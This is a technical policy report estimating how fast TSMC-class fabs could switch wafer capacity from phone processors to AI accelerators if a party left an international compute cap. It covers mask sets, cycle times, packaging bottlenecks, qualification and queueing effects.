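# Diverting existing leading-edge wafer capacity from consumer chips to AI accelerators

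## Leading-edge wafer capacity and the question a compute cap raises

The newest phone and laptop processors are made in the same factories as AI accelerators, the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Most of those factories belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes both Apple's iPhone processors and Nvidia's AI chips. If governments agreed to limit accelerators, phone chips would still be legal, the factories would keep running, and whoever controlled them would still have most of what they needed to mass-produce accelerators. How fast could a factory switch from phone chips to accelerators without new construction, and how many accelerators would the switch yield within a year or so?

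A compute cap is an agreed limit on AI computing power. It might apply to the computing power each party owns, the number of chips factories make, or the computation used to train a model. Breakout time, a phrase from nuclear arms control, is the time a party leaving the cap needs to gain a chosen amount of computing power above it. A breakout time means little unless the amount is stated, because adding a hundred thousand accelerators involves different bottlenecks from adding five million.

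### From a silicon disc to a server

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of pure silicon 300 millimetres across. A fab, the factory that processes wafers, builds transistors and wiring on the disc layer by layer, through hundreds of steps of coating, printing, etching and cleaning. The printing uses masks, plates that each hold the pattern of one layer, and every chip design needs its own set. For the finest layers, a machine reflects extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light off the mask onto the wafer. After the last layer, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield.

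Of this equipment, only the mask set is specific to one product. The printing machines, etchers and furnaces can process any design that follows the rules of the process, so a fab can divert capacity by changing the mask set and making accelerators instead of phone processors on the next blank wafer. In practice, the switch is more complicated because products differ in their layers and in the time they need on each tool.

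A node is one generation of manufacturing process, with its own sequence of steps and its own design rules (the geometric limits on a chip's layout). Names such as 3nm once referred to a length on the chip but are now only labels. Each node is a family of variants. TSMC's 3nm family started with N3B, which had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). N3E, a later variant that uses far fewer EUV layers, was more widely adopted. Two 3nm chips can therefore go through different manufacturing steps.

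A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and AMD own no leading-edge fabs, so they send the foundry a finished design (a step called tape-out) and then order wafers. The industry measures capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers entering production, rather than in chips. The number of chips per wafer depends heavily on die size. By geometry, a wafer has room for about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor, but only about 65 of 800 square millimetres, which is typical of big accelerators and near the largest die that current machines can print. A thousand wafers could therefore supply over half a million phones, but at most about 65,000 large accelerator dies before yield losses. Nvidia's Rubin, its 2026 generation, uses two of these dies per unit.

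An accelerator die also has to be combined with memory and packaged before it can be used. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divides a chip into logic, memory and packaging. The logic is the die from the foundry. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Advanced packaging joins the two in one unit. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of that step at about 90%, mostly under the name CoWoS. Final testing follows, then assembly onto a board and into a server. Phone processors need neither HBM nor CoWoS, so diverting their wafers to accelerators doesn't free up any of the memory or packaging capacity that accelerators require.

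Accounts of how scarce packaging is in 2026 conflict. In March, Chiam and colleagues judged that CoWoS constraints were easing and that wafers had become the main bottleneck. Four months later, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed rival suppliers. Wei's account is more recent and comes from the company that does most of the packaging. Extra wafers may therefore pile up waiting to be packaged.

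### Which products share which nodes

On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said 3nm is used for smartphones, high-performance computing and AI, cars, and connected devices. The AI uses include HBM base dies, the logic layer at the bottom of a memory stack, so HBM competes for some of the same wafers as the accelerators it serves. Demand for 2nm, which entered volume production in late 2025, comes from both phones and AI.

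TSMC gave its revenue by node on an October call, which 张 (2026) transcribed in Chinese in *台积电法说会*. Those shares appear below beside the main products. Chiam and colleagues name most of the chips, and Morgan (2026) names AMD's 2nm parts in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*.

| TSMC node family | Share of wafer revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Phone and PC chips | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
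| 2nm | 8% | New phone processors | AMD MI450 (compute dies) and the Venice server processor |
| 3nm | 33% | Apple A17 to A19 and M3 to M5; Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite; MediaTek Dimensity; Intel Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake | Nvidia Rubin and its companion processor Vera; Google TPU v7; Amazon Trainium3; AMD MI350X |
| 5nm, including 4nm | 28% | Earlier phone and PC processors | Nvidia Blackwell |

Newer wafers cost more, so 5nm would make up a larger share of leading-edge wafers than of leading-edge revenue. TSMC's revenue by product type is a poor guide to how much capacity could still be diverted. Smartphones brought in 21% of revenue in the third quarter and high-performance computing 68%, but high-performance computing includes laptop processors and ordinary server chips as well as accelerators.

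Consumer chips and AI accelerators overlap most at 3nm. Consumer chips dominated the node until 2026, when nearly every large accelerator family converged on it, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI chips to take just under 60% of its output this year. Phone designers are moving to 2nm, partly because 3nm wafers are so hard to get, but of the accelerators in the table, only AMD's has its compute dies at 2nm. A simple count of "leading-edge capacity" hides this mismatch. Nvidia, for example, could not directly use a 2nm line that now makes phone wafers, because Rubin's masks do not fit the process.

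Samsung and Intel add slightly to this capacity. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung's foundry has won Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which Tesla is also developing at TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Samsung also makes its own phone processors and is one of the three HBM suppliers, an unusual combination for a party considering breakout. Intel makes some PC processors in its own fabs and buys others from TSMC. It also sells EMIB, an alternative to CoWoS that Amazon and Google are adopting to different degrees. According to Akimitsu, 92% of leading-edge logic production is in Taiwan. That figure comes from 2021 research, and TSMC has since expanded in Arizona, but TSMC would remain central to the question under any plausible correction.

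### How long a new fab takes

Diversion would matter much less if anyone could build a new fab in a few months. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey (2021) measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days. Permits and planning before construction bring the total to more than two years. Japan was fastest at 584 days, and Southeast Asia was slowest at 781. In the 2010s, Taiwan averaged 642 days and the United States 918.

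The sample mixes old, simple fabs with modern ones and leaves out extensions to existing plants, so it could overstate or understate how long a leading-edge site takes today. Figures from the construction industry are in the same range. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives 19 months for Taiwan, from permitting and design to handover. In a talk covered by Semiconductor Digest, an Exyte executive gave 38 months for the United States and 34 for Europe, counting up to the first wafers.

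A new fab also starts with low output. By Wei's own rule, which the industry site SemiWiki quotes, a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but the company expects volume production only in the third quarter of 2027 because it must first install and prove the tools. TSMC appears to be moving faster in Tainan, where it already makes 3nm wafers. In October 2026 it announced a further 3nm fab there for the first half of 2028, some 15 to 20 months later, though preparation may have begun before the announcement.

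A reasonable estimate is that a new fab takes two years to reach first output and three or more to reach full output. Diverting existing capacity is worth studying because it might supply AI accelerators sooner. The wait for new fabs would be shorter for a party that withdrew from a compute cap with fabs already half built, and TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October 2026.

Line conversion is a middle option between building a new fab and changing which chips an existing line makes. It means refitting tools and floor space inside an existing building from one node to another. TSMC is converting 5nm tools to 3nm in Taiwan and shifting some work between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. Conversion changes how many wafers a node can process, but which chips to make on those wafers is still a separate decision.

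### Four starting points

How long a diversion takes depends mostly on what already exists on the day it begins.

- (a) An accelerator already in production on the same node gets more wafers. The mask set, process settings, test programs and package design all exist. The foundry starts fewer wafers of a phone chip and more of, say, Rubin.
- (b) The foundry moves the accelerator's design to another line of the same node, perhaps in another building or country. The layout stays as it is, but the receiving line has to pass qualification, the tests that show its chips are reliable enough for volume shipment.
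- (c) Engineers port the design to another node or foundry. They redo the layout under new design rules, the foundry makes a new mask set, and testing begins again. Putting Rubin on a 2nm phone line would be a port.
- (d) A party without a usable design develops a new accelerator, starting from the architecture and ending with the software that makes the chip useful.

Variants within a family make the distinction between (a) and (c) less clear. Google's TPU v7 uses N3E, while Rubin and Trainium3 use N3P, a later version, so spare wafers on one variant may not suit an accelerator designed for the other.

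For (c), Wei told an analyst who asked in July about competition from Samsung and Intel that choosing a foundry's technology and ramping it up takes about five years. That figure is best read as a ceiling. It covers test chips, joint development, preparing capacity and the climb to high volume, whereas a diversion would use capacity that already exists, and TSMC has an obvious interest in making it sound hard to leave. Tesla's choice to develop the same chips at two foundries suggests a way around the delay, since a company that has paid in advance to port its design starts from (a) at either one.

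A cap would change a party's starting point. While accelerators are in mass production, whoever controls the fab can start from (a). After several years without accelerator production, the mask sets would be in storage, the packaging lines might have closed, and phone chips would have moved to nodes for which no accelerator design exists. The same party would then start from (c) or (d), even with more consumer wafers available to divert.

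### The kinds of evidence

No foundry has ever switched a large part of a leading-edge node from phone chips to accelerators on command, so the answer has to come from partial evidence. Engineering timelines show how long each production step takes, but they describe a batch of wafers in a fab that is otherwise running normally. Queueing theory and simulation address how a bulk change would affect the rest of the fab, using simplified models of factories. Contracts, company filings and law help show whether a foundry is allowed to take wafer capacity away from Apple, but they are a weaker guide to what a government would do in an emergency.

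The two real historical shocks were the American cutoff of the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and the shortage of car chips in 2021. Neither was a switch from phone chips to accelerators. The shifts of 2025 and 2026 do involve accelerators, but ordinary demand drives them, and TSMC knows its customers' product plans years ahead. Capacity estimates convert wafers into accelerators, so they depend on assumptions about die size, yield, packaging and memory. Only scenario analysis deals with a cap directly, but it depends on a guess about how much accelerator production the cap would have left running. That amount determines whether a party starts from (a) or from something much slower.

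## Engineering timelines from a changed order to a finished accelerator

Suppose a foundry starts accelerator wafers in place of phone chip wafers. If the line already makes the accelerator, which is starting point (a), the first extra wafers leave the fab three to four months later. The finished accelerators reach servers perhaps two or three months after that. The other starting points require more work before the first wafer can start: usually a duplicate mask set for (b), a new layout for (c) and an entire design for (d).

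Nearly all published durations describe ordinary commercial work, in which the customer has every reason to test carefully. A government in a hurry could save time by skipping tests, accepting more faulty chips and paying for several attempts in parallel. It could also cause delays that no single customer would, for instance by sending many designs to the same mask shop in the same month. Emergency work could therefore be faster or slower than the published durations.

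### Design and verification

Only (d) needs this whole step, though (c) needs much of it. Engineers first choose an architecture, which sets how many compute units and how much memory the chip has and how its parts connect. They then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes the logic, and design software turns the code into circuits and arranges them on the die. Alongside this work, engineers verify the design by simulating it and trying to find errors while they can still fix them cheaply.

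A new leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to bring to market and costs well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers, according to *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors. Verification often accounts for more than half of that cost because a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars. Design work alone takes 18 months to two years for an ASIC, a chip built for one kind of job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026).

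Jalapeño, the chip in that article, is a useful test of these ranges. It is OpenAI's first accelerator, developed with the chip company Broadcom to run language models rather than train them. It is about as hard to make as any accelerator. Tom's Hardware estimated the main die at around 840 square millimetres and counted six HBM stacks around it. OpenAI advertised nine months from the start of design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts who examined the chip in OpenAI's labs, counted about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. The two figures can both be right because they count from different events. The longer one is more relevant to a party at starting point (d), which would also have to assemble a team. Such a party might also lack a partner like Broadcom, which reuses blocks of logic from one customer's chip to the next.

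Sixteen months from mid-2024 puts the tape-out in late 2025. Samples were running in the lab at their target speed by June 2026, and OpenAI was still reporting test results that August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the company expected at the time to have only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027. A well-funded company with an experienced partner needed about two and a half years to get from the first hire to the first working systems, and about half of that came after the design was finished.

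The plan also seems to have slipped. *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (TechNode, February 2025) cited a Reuters report that the chip would tape out by mid-2025. Reuters' sources described a chip focused on training, so OpenAI may have changed the design as well as the date.

### Making the masks

The tape-out file describes every shape on every layer. Because light blurs and distorts shapes this small, the foundry's computers first alter the patterns so they print correctly, a step called optical proximity correction. An electron-beam machine then writes each pattern onto a mask blank, and the mask shop inspects and repairs the mask.

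TSMC does not publish the number of masks in a 3nm set, so any estimate relies on older and indirect figures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before EUV production began, gave 60 layers for 14nm and 10nm chips and 80 to 85 for 7nm. It projected 100 for 5nm without EUV, though fabs did have EUV by then. In *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, a later discussion in the same publication, Aki Fujimura of the mask-software company D2S said counts had passed 100 in some cases before EUV and had improved since. One EUV exposure can replace two or three exposures on the older deep-ultraviolet machines. About 80 masks is a fair assumption for a 3nm chip, and 70 to 90 is a plausible range.

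The number of EUV masks is better documented. TSMC's 5nm process can use EUV on up to 14 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* reports analysts' estimates of up to 25 EUV layers for N3B, the original 3nm process. Tom's Hardware's *TMSC's 3nm Update* gives up to 19 for N3E.

Writing the masks is fairly quick. Mask makers in a 2020 survey reported an average of 12.14 hours per mask on multi-beam writers, which draw with many electron beams at once (TMCnet, 2020). At that rate, 80 masks would take one machine 40 days, or ten machines four days. Preparation and inspection add to this. In the older survey that Semiconductor Engineering used, the whole turnaround for one mask was expected to reach 9.5 days at 10nm and 7nm. EUV masks take longer than the best deep-ultraviolet masks, and 70%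 of respondents to a 2022 survey covered by Semiconductor Digest expected that to continue.

Some masks also fail. EUV mask yield was 91% in the 2020 survey. If failures are independent, a shop making the 19 EUV masks for an N3E chip has about a 17% chance of getting them all right the first time, and should expect to remake about two. The remakes add only days or weeks because the shop can make them in parallel.

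*ZettaLith* (2025) gives two to three months for the complete job, from the first data preparation to production-ready masks. The figure is for TSMC's coming A16 node, where some layers need two EUV exposures each. The paper also proposes a chip architecture and presents faster mask preparation as one of its advantages, so a high estimate would help its case. One to three months is a reasonable range for a 3nm set. A duplicate of an existing set should take less time, since the computation is already done.

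The cost of a mask set is a minor obstacle. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* put it above $10 million at 7nm and predicted about $40 million at 3nm. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) puts it above $30 million at 2nm. That is under a tenth of the cost of designing the chip, and Germain Fenger of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that mask cost matters less for leading-edge computing products than for low-margin ones. It would hardly matter to a government trying to break out of a compute cap.

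### Wafer processing and the cycle-time rule

The fab itself takes the largest share of the time in starting point (a). Engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

cycle time = number of mask layers × days per layer

Each layer repeats nearly the same steps, so the number of layers predicts the time fairly well. Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that an average fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best fabs about 0.8. Multiplying those rates by the assumed layer counts for a 3nm chip gives the following times in days.

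| Days per layer (published) | 70 layers (assumed) | 80 layers (assumed) | 90 layers (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56 | 64 | 72 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 105 | 120 | 135 |

Leachman's rates predate EUV, so they need checking against newer figures. In the same article, an ASML executive predicted that EUV would take at least a month off the cycle at 7nm, though ASML sells the machines. Later figures suggest that extra complexity has since offset any such saving. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on how quickly hardware can change, quotes a 2021 figure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, of 14 to 20 weeks (98 to 140 days) for advanced processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2nm. Three to four months is therefore a better working estimate for 3nm than the two months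 that the best published rate would give. A mature process also runs faster than a new one, which slightly favours 3nm over 2nm for diverting wafers.

Wafers could physically be processed in much less than three months. According to EmbeddedRelated, an engineering site, they spend most of their time in the fab waiting for a machine. *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, a SemiWiki forum post by jms_embedded, estimates from published figures that each layer takes about 5 to 16 hours of actual processing. For 80 layers, that would be 17 to 53 days. The calculation is informal, but it is consistent with the plans of Rapidus, a Japanese foundry that aims to start mass production at 2nm in 2027. Rapidus promises 50 days for normal wafers and 15 for hot lots, the batches that go ahead of all others, but has yet to show those times in volume production. Established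 fabs run hot lots too, but they can't put thousands of diverted wafers a month at the front of every queue.

### Packaging, test and server assembly

When a wafer leaves the fab, probes test each die so that only the good ones go on to packaging. A CoWoS line mounts the good dies and the HBM stacks on a shared piece of silicon that wires them together, then attaches that piece to a circuit substrate. After final testing and assembly, the manufacturer tests the server or rack as a system.

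Far fewer public figures are available for these steps than for the fab. The estimate of two to three months for all of them together is an assumption, and it applies to a packaging line with spare capacity and HBM already in stock. Neither condition held in the summer of 2026. Memory fabs also take time to make HBM, so if a party ordered it on the day it diverted its wafers, the logic dies could easily be finished before the HBM was ready.

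As a rough check, TechNode's summary of the Reuters report gives about six months from a typical tape-out to a finished chip, or less for a customer that pays extra. If masks take one to three months and wafers take three to four, that leaves between zero and about two months for packaging. That range applies to a handful of samples, and volume production takes longer.

### First silicon, respins and qualification

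The first chips from a new design, called first silicon, often have faults that simulation missed. In a 2024 industry survey by the Wilson Research Group, quoted by Wang, only 14% of chip projects reported success with first silicon, and 75% ran behind schedule. A design-software vendor sponsored the survey, which covers all kinds of chips, many from teams less experienced than Nvidia's or Broadcom's. Even so, a plan that depends on first silicon working is risky.

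When first silicon fails, the chip needs a respin, in which the designers correct the layout, the mask shop makes new masks and the fab runs new wafers. If the fault is in the wiring and the fab held some wafers back before the wiring layers, it can finish them with a few new masks, and the delay might be about three months. If the fault is in the transistor layers, the fab must start again with blank wafers, and the delay is closer to six months. Wang defines the expected delivery time as the time for a clean first pass plus the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the delay it causes. If 86% of projects need one respin of three to six months, the average delay is 2.6 to 5.2 months, and more if some need a second.

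A chip that works must still be qualified. Wang separates three activities that people often treat as one. Functional testing checks whether the design works across different temperatures, voltages and software. Production screening checks each chip for defects. Reliability qualification checks whether chips will survive years of use, and this is hard to shorten because the test consists of waiting. In a common operating-life test, set out by the industry standards body JEDEC, engineers run sample chips at high temperature, often above their normal voltage, for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Packaging the samples, running this and the other stress tests, and analysing any failures probably takes two to three months.

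Stress testing is the easiest part to shorten in an emergency. The tests protect customers from chips that fail in the third year, but a party racing for computing power over the next twelve months might not care about that. It could install the accelerators while the tests ran and accept some early failures. Production screening is harder to skip because without it, dead chips end up packaged with working HBM, and the memory is lost too.

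In starting point (b), the foundry must match the second line to the first. Two lines of the same node can differ in tool models, equipment age and hundreds of small settings, and an accelerator die is so large that a slight rise in defects noticeably reduces output. The foundry runs trial wafers of the accelerator on the receiving line and compares transistor speed, leakage and yield with the original. Intel long avoided much of this work by building its fabs as near-duplicates, a policy it called Copy Exactly. If the receiving line already makes phone chips on the same variant, its process has already been qualified, and the accelerator needs only a product-level check. Trial wafers take a full pass through the fab, so matching still delays volume production by three to four months, plus two to three for packaged samples and stress tests, unless the foundry starts volume wafers before the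 results arrive.

An accelerator already in volume production on the line skips nearly all of this work, including the reliability tests. A large increase in volume may require duplicate masks, since masks wear out and several printing machines may need the same layer at once, but the foundry can order those while the first extra wafers are being processed. The accelerator still has to go through wafer fabrication, packaging, screening and assembly.

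### Whether a phone slot can take an accelerator

All of this assumes that a wafer start freed from a phone chip suits the accelerator. How well it does depends on the node variant. TSMC's variants fall into groups that share design rules, and a design is easy to move within a group but hard to move between groups.

According to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, the 4nm versions N4, N4P, N4C and N4X are all compatible with 5nm design rules, and at 2nm the later N2P keeps the rules of N2. The 3nm versions are not all compatible. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* explains that N3E and N3B are unrelated processes with very different design rules. N3P, however, is an optical shrink of N3E, which means that the foundry prints almost the same layout slightly smaller. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* confirms that N3P keeps N3E's design rules and can use the same circuit blocks.

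Two processes can share design rules and still need different masks. Google's TPU v7, an N3E chip, would have to be taped out again with a new mask set before it could be made on N3P, though this would take little engineering compared with a full port. TSMC's earlier move from 7nm to 6nm shows two ways to do this. In what TSMC calls a re-tape-out, the customer kept the old layout and die size and still gained some yield from the simpler process. In a new tape-out, the customer redid the layout with denser cells and got a smaller die. A company in a hurry would choose the re-tape-out because it avoids redoing the layout.

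The easiest production slots to reassign to Nvidia's Rubin, which uses N3P, are those of other N3P chips, such as Apple's A19 phone processor and M5 laptop processor. Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake are a worse match because they use N3B. The EUV capacity used for their wafers would still be useful, and could perhaps print more wafers than it does now. SemiAnalysis once estimated that an N3 wafer needs 30 to 35 EUV exposures and that ten EUV machines could handle only about 15,000 such wafers a month. Other estimates give 25 EUV layers, and the exposure count is probably higher because some layers take two exposures. N3E needs at most 19, with no double exposures. By simple proportion, the same machines could print 24,000 to 28,000 N3E wafers a month if the rest of the line could keep up, which it probably couldn't without some refitting.

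Within one variant, a phone chip and an accelerator differ mostly in their masks. A chip designer builds logic from a library, a catalogue of small ready-made circuits called cells. TSMC's 3nm libraries include cells with different numbers of fins, the raised strips of silicon that form the transistor, so a designer can choose speed in one part of the chip and low power in another. The fab prints both kinds of cell with the same steps, so an accelerator and a phone chip can use different mixes of them without changes to the production line.

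The metal stack, the set of wiring layers above the transistors, matters more. Customers choose the number and thickness of these layers. Accelerators draw far more current than phone chips and often need extra thick layers to carry it. They may also need special capacitors in the wiring. TSMC offers a high-capacity type and another for cost-sensitive products. An accelerator with three more layers than an 80-layer phone chip would use about 4% more printing steps, most of them on the machines that make wiring. A thousand phone slots therefore supply slightly fewer than a thousand accelerator slots, unless those machines have spare time.

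Moving a chip design from one process family to another requires a redesign. The spacing between neighbouring transistor gates is 6 nanometres tighter in TSMC's first 3nm process than in 5nm, according to James in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. The cells and wiring of an accelerator from the 5nm family, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, are drawn for the wider spacing, so its layout breaks the rules of a 3nm line almost everywhere. Engineers can keep the architecture and most of the RTL, but they have to place and wire the circuits again with a new library. They also need new versions of the analogue blocks that drive the HBM and the links between chips. Those blocks depend so closely on the behaviour of individual transistors that software can't simply translate them.

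The step to 2nm is larger because the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on all sides instead of wrapping over fins. In *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility*, AnandTech expected this change to require new design methods and circuit blocks. Samsung's processes have their own rules, libraries and transistor structures, so a TSMC design cannot run there even on a node with the same number in its name. How long a port takes depends mostly on whether the foundry or its suppliers already have the HBM and link circuits working on the target process. The assumed time for an experienced team to port a design is six to twelve months from decision to tape-out, compared with 16 to 24 months for a design from scratch.

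### Critical paths for the four starting points

A critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. In every case it ends with three to four months in the fab and two to three months of packaging, test and assembly, for a total of five to seven months. The table adds the months of work that come before these steps. The early-start column assumes that the foundry starts volume wafers as soon as it has masks and risks having to throw those wafers away. The careful-start column assumes that it first runs trial wafers (three to four months) and then tests the samples (two to three months).

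| Starting point | Work before the first wafer | First accelerators in servers, early start | First accelerators in servers, careful start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Same accelerator, same line | None | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| (b) Same node, another line | Duplicate masks, 1–2 (assumed) | 6–9 | 11–16 |
| (c) Port to another node or foundry | Redesign, 6–12 (assumed); masks, 1–3 | 12–22 | 17–29 |
| (d) New accelerator | Design and verification, 16–24; masks, 1–3 | 22–34 | 27–41 |

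None of the totals includes a respin, which would add about three to six months to (c) or (d). An early start is a sensible risk for (b), because the design is known to work and only the match between the two lines is in doubt. It is harder to justify for (c) and (d) given the 14% success rate, so the careful column is more realistic for them. Jalapeño took about 30 months from the first hire to the first systems, which is within both ranges for (d).

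The ends of these ranges are approximate. The low totals assume that every step goes well and the high totals that none does, so a typical case should fall nearer the middle. The totals for (b) and (c) are less reliable than the total for (a) because they depend more on steps with assumed durations, which have the least public evidence.

The delay considerably reduces how much of the diverted capacity reaches servers within a year. If a foundry diverts 10,000 wafer starts a month under (a), it starts 120,000 accelerator wafers in twelve months, but only chips from the 50,000 to 70,000 wafers started in the first five to seven months are in servers by the end. A careful start under (b) delivers chips from at most 10,000 wafers in that time, and a port normally delivers none.

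At 10,000 starts a month and a cycle of three to four months, the fab has 30,000 to 40,000 unfinished phone wafers in the line on the day of the switch. These wafers cannot become accelerators, because the phone chip's pattern is in the silicon from the first printed layer and later masks cannot move the transistors. The foundry can finish the wafers, set them aside or scrap them.

Finishing the phone wafers already in the line would barely delay the accelerators, because the phone wafers are further along and mostly need machines that the first accelerator wafers will not reach for weeks. Phone makers would then keep receiving chips for three or four months after the decision. Scrapping the wafers would clear the later steps and might save the accelerators a few weeks, but it would sacrifice several months of phone production that the fab has already partly paid for. A party that wanted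 speed above all might scrap them, but it would save more time by having HBM in stock.

### What AI design tools change

OpenAI says its own models helped to speed up Jalapeño's design. It is hard to know how much they shortened the schedule, because Broadcom's reuse of existing logic would have shortened it anyway. Other evidence from 2026 is more specific about what AI tools did.

The agent in *Design Conductor* designed a 1.5-gigahertz processor able to run the Linux operating system. Two months later, its successor in *Design Conductor 2.0* took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running language models. It chose the architecture, wrote and verified the logic, adjusted the timing and loaded the result onto an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire to imitate other circuits. These steps cover most of the early work in (d), but the design was much smaller than a Rubin, and an FPGA needs neither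 masks nor a wafer run. In *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026), students used a language model to write and revise RTL, and eleven designs from the project passed the final checks before fabrication. Mentors and professional engineers finished nine of them. The project used a 130nm process, many generations behind the leading edge, and each revision had to pass tests in conventional simulators and checking software.

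Wang collects reports from design-software companies of large gains on particular tasks. Synopsys claims up to a fiftyfold reduction in the time to validated RTL in one workflow, and Cadence says one validation loop fell from five weeks to under a day. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported that faster computing sped up some of the pattern calculations for making masks by 40 to 60 times. These are vendors' figures for selected tasks, and Wang warns against multiplying them together or treating them as cuts to a whole schedule.

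Wang's model divides an illustrative chip project into design (15% of the time), verification (35%), physical layout and checks (20%), fabrication and assembly (20%) and testing of the finished silicon (10%), and adds 3% for the overhead of managing the new tools. In the middle scenario, design becomes four times as fast, verification twice as fast and the later stages only slightly faster, and the project takes 32% less time. Even if design and verification took no time, the overhead and the other stages at their original speed would take 53% of the original schedule. The shares are invented, but under any split in which the physical steps are substantial, speeding up design and verification alone would leave much of the schedule in place.

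The tools could save more time by preventing respins, since each respin adds months in the fab as well as months of design. Better verification might also make an early start under (c) or (d) a reasonable risk. The 14% survey figure is from 2024, before most of these tools existed, and could already be out of date.

Progress here has been fast enough that a party planning for (d) should not count on 16 to 24 months of design time as a lasting barrier. The physical steps set a firmer limit. Even with no design time, a careful start on a new accelerator would take 11 to 17 months for masks, trial wafers, sample tests, volume wafers and packaging, about as long as a careful move of an existing accelerator to a second line. Under (a) there is no design work to shorten, so the five to seven months stay as they are.

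## What queueing theory and simulation say about changing a fab's products

The estimate of five to seven months under starting point (a) assumes that diverted wafers move through the fab as fast as wafers do now. But cycle time depends on how busy the machines are, and a new product mix changes which machines are busy. A large diversion could therefore slow the fab or reduce the number of wafers it can process, even if every mask is ready.

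### Why a full fab is slow

Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25. Unlike cars on an assembly line, they return to the same groups of machines for layer after layer. *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023) uses one of the smallest models of this, Intel's Minifab, in which each wafer takes six steps on three workstations, visiting each twice. A 3nm wafer returns to the printing area about 80 times. On each visit it queues with wafers at other layers and wafers for other products, so a delay at one group of machines affects wafers at every stage of production.

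Little's law connects the size of these queues to the time wafers spend in the fab:

work in progress = throughput × cycle time

By Little's law, work in progress (the number of unfinished wafers) equals throughput (the number finished per month) multiplied by cycle time in months. The law holds for long-run averages, whatever order the fab processes its lots in. A line that finishes 10,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of 3.5 months holds 35,000 unfinished wafers. If a change of products lengthens the cycle time to 4.5 months and throughput recovers to its old level, the line will hold 45,000. The extra 10,000 wafers represent a one-time loss of a month's output, which is significant if accelerators are counted after a year.

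Kingman's formula approximates the average wait at a single machine:

W ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × τ

- W is the average wait before processing starts.
- ρ is utilisation, the share of its available time that the machine is busy.
- τ is the average processing time per lot.
- cₐ and cₛ measure how irregular the arrivals and the processing times are. Each is a standard deviation divided by a mean, so it is 0 for perfectly regular timing and 1 for one common kind of random timing.

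Suppose a lot takes one hour to process and both measures of irregularity are 1. At 85% utilisation the average wait is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 hours. At 97% it is 0.97/0.03, or 32 hours. The busier machine processes 14% more lots, but the average wait is almost six times as long.

The effect is smaller in a whole fab because similar machines share a queue. With ten machines and otherwise the same assumptions, the wait rises from about 0.35 hours to 3 hours. In a simulation by Oliver Rose, listed in the Winter Simulation Conference's *WSC 2006 Abstracts*, cycle time dropped considerably when he enlarged every group of machines and kept utilisation the same. TSMC's very large fabs should benefit from having more machines in each group.

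Most groups of machines are also less busy than the bottleneck. SMT2020 is a set of public fab models that researchers use to compare scheduling methods. *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) describes its high-volume version, which has 1,054 machines in 105 groups and makes two products. The seven busiest groups, all in lithography, ran at 93% utilization or more. At full load, the median lot took 2.63 times its raw processing time, the time it would need in an empty fab. For the product that takes longer to make, that is about 75 days instead of 28.7, so a typical lot spends over 60% of its time waiting.

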